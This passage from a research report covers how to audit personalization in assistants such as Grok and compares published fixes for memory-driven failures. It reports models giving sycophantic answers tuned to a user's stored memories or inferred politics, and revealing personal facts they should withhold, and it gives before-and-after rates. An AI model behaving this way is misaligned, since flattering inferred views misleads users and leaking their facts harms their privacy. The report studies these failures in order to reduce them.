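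The experiment tested X's feed, not Grok, but the same design could be used to create opposite versions of a footprint. Two artificial accounts could behave identically except that one follows gun-rights accounts and the other gun-control accounts. They would need to last long enough to build a history, but X suspended nearly half of the accounts that Alizadeh and colleagues created.

Real accounts would have to come from volunteers. An auditor might recruit 300 people across the political spectrum and ask them about their actual views, income and reasons for following particular accounts. Each volunteer would ask the assistant the same ten questions with personalization on and with it off, in random order, starting a new chat for every question. If Dana volunteered, the auditor would learn why she follows gun-rights accounts and could check whether the assistant had guessed wrong.

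The 3,000 pairs would provide less information than 3,000 independent ones, because answers to the same person tend to be similar. If each person had 10 pairs and the correlation between their results were 0.1, the usual correction would divide the total by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, leaving the equivalent of about 1,580 independent pairs.

This design works only where users can switch personalization off, as they can with Grok. Even then, the auditor has to trust that the setting removes all personalization.

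Companies could help most by letting approved auditors ask Dana's question with another volunteer's data in place of hers, with permission from both. The auditors could then run all four versions inside the real product. They would also need a record of the text the model received, the exact version of the model, and notice of any change during the audit. Without the record, they could show that two answers differed but not whether the inference, the user profile or the model's instructions caused the difference.

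The audit would create privacy risks. The transcripts could reveal what an assistant has inferred about a volunteer's health or politics, and might include posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Volunteers should be able to read their transcripts and remove anything before the auditor sees it, although this would bias the results if they mostly removed the most intrusive answers. Auditors may also need legal protection. Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic to check that they could lawfully collect data from X.

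### Fixes and what they cost

Researchers have tested several ways of making models use memories more carefully. Most of these studies include some check on usefulness, so readers can estimate how much helpfulness the models keep.

*PersistBench* tested two filters. One passes on only memories whose text is similar enough to the question, and the other uses a second model to choose which memories to pass on. Bensal and colleagues tried adding a warning that memories may be opinions, having Mem0 record the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, and replacing extracted notes with plain summaries.

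*MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) first showed that removing false memories isn't enough, because a model's accuracy fell from 96% to 77% when it was given only accurate and relevant memories. Its method has the model imagine different tasks in which a memory might come up, decide what the memory can justify in the current task, and then write the answer within those limits. For example, if the user is a cardiologist, the model may use more technical language but must not favour the user's preferred treatment. This is very close to the invariance rule.

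| Fix | Failure measured | Before | After | Helpfulness kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict similarity filter | Sycophancy | 88% | 14% | 4% | *PersistBench* |
| Second model chooses memories | Intrusion of unrelated memories | 50% | 31% | 90% | *PersistBench* |
| Warning about memories | Switching to a wrong moral answer | 41% | 27% | 98% | Bensal and colleagues |
| Recording the assistant's side | Switching to a wrong moral answer | 41% | 20% | 103% | Bensal and colleagues |
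| Summaries instead of notes | Switching to a wrong moral answer | 41% | 13% | 103% | Bensal and colleagues |
| MemAdapter, with a basic retrieval system | Sycophancy | 80% | 54% | 99% | Ning and colleagues |

The helpfulness figures are calculated from the published results. They assume that a model without memories would fail every *PersistBench* question that needs one, and would guess at random on the ten-option recall test that Bensal and colleagues used. The table can't be used to rank the fixes because the tests differ too much.

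Bensal and colleagues don't yet recommend that products switch to summaries, despite their apparent advantages. Their version can't update old summaries, so contradictions would build up over the years. When the assistant's side of the conversation was also recorded, Mem0 often stored the assistant's correction as something the user believed.

Even with MemAdapter, models still failed more than half of the sycophancy items. With GPT-5.6, it lowered accuracy on questions that called for personal information under three of five memory systems, by up to nine points. MemAdapter also needs several extra steps for each reply, which would make an assistant slower and more expensive.

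Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off among five other methods. The methods that improved restraint most, by up to 20%, often weakened the assistant's recall of facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) groups memories by subject, which seems to do little to reduce sycophancy, according to Ning and colleagues.

Training may work better than instructions for some failures. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to judge which facts suit which recipient. Across 48 *CIMemories* tasks, the trained model inappropriately revealed fewer than 5% of the facts it should have withheld in some tasks, compared with about 26% before training. A model that revealed nothing would score 0%, so this figure should be read alongside a completeness score.

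All of these fixes act on written memories, and none has been tried on a list of likes. The similarity filter seems especially unsuitable for Dana's question about the gun law. The gun-rights accounts she follows are probably the closest match in her footprint to that question, so the filter would likely keep them and discard the facts about her marathons. In the bait items of *OP-Bench*, one memory system retrieved memories that were about 80% similar to questions they had no bearing on. The strict filter in *PersistBench* reduced sycophancy only by discarding nearly everything, including memories that users needed. A better filter would keep a fact only if it changes the right answer, which is harder to judge than whether the fact concerns the same subject.
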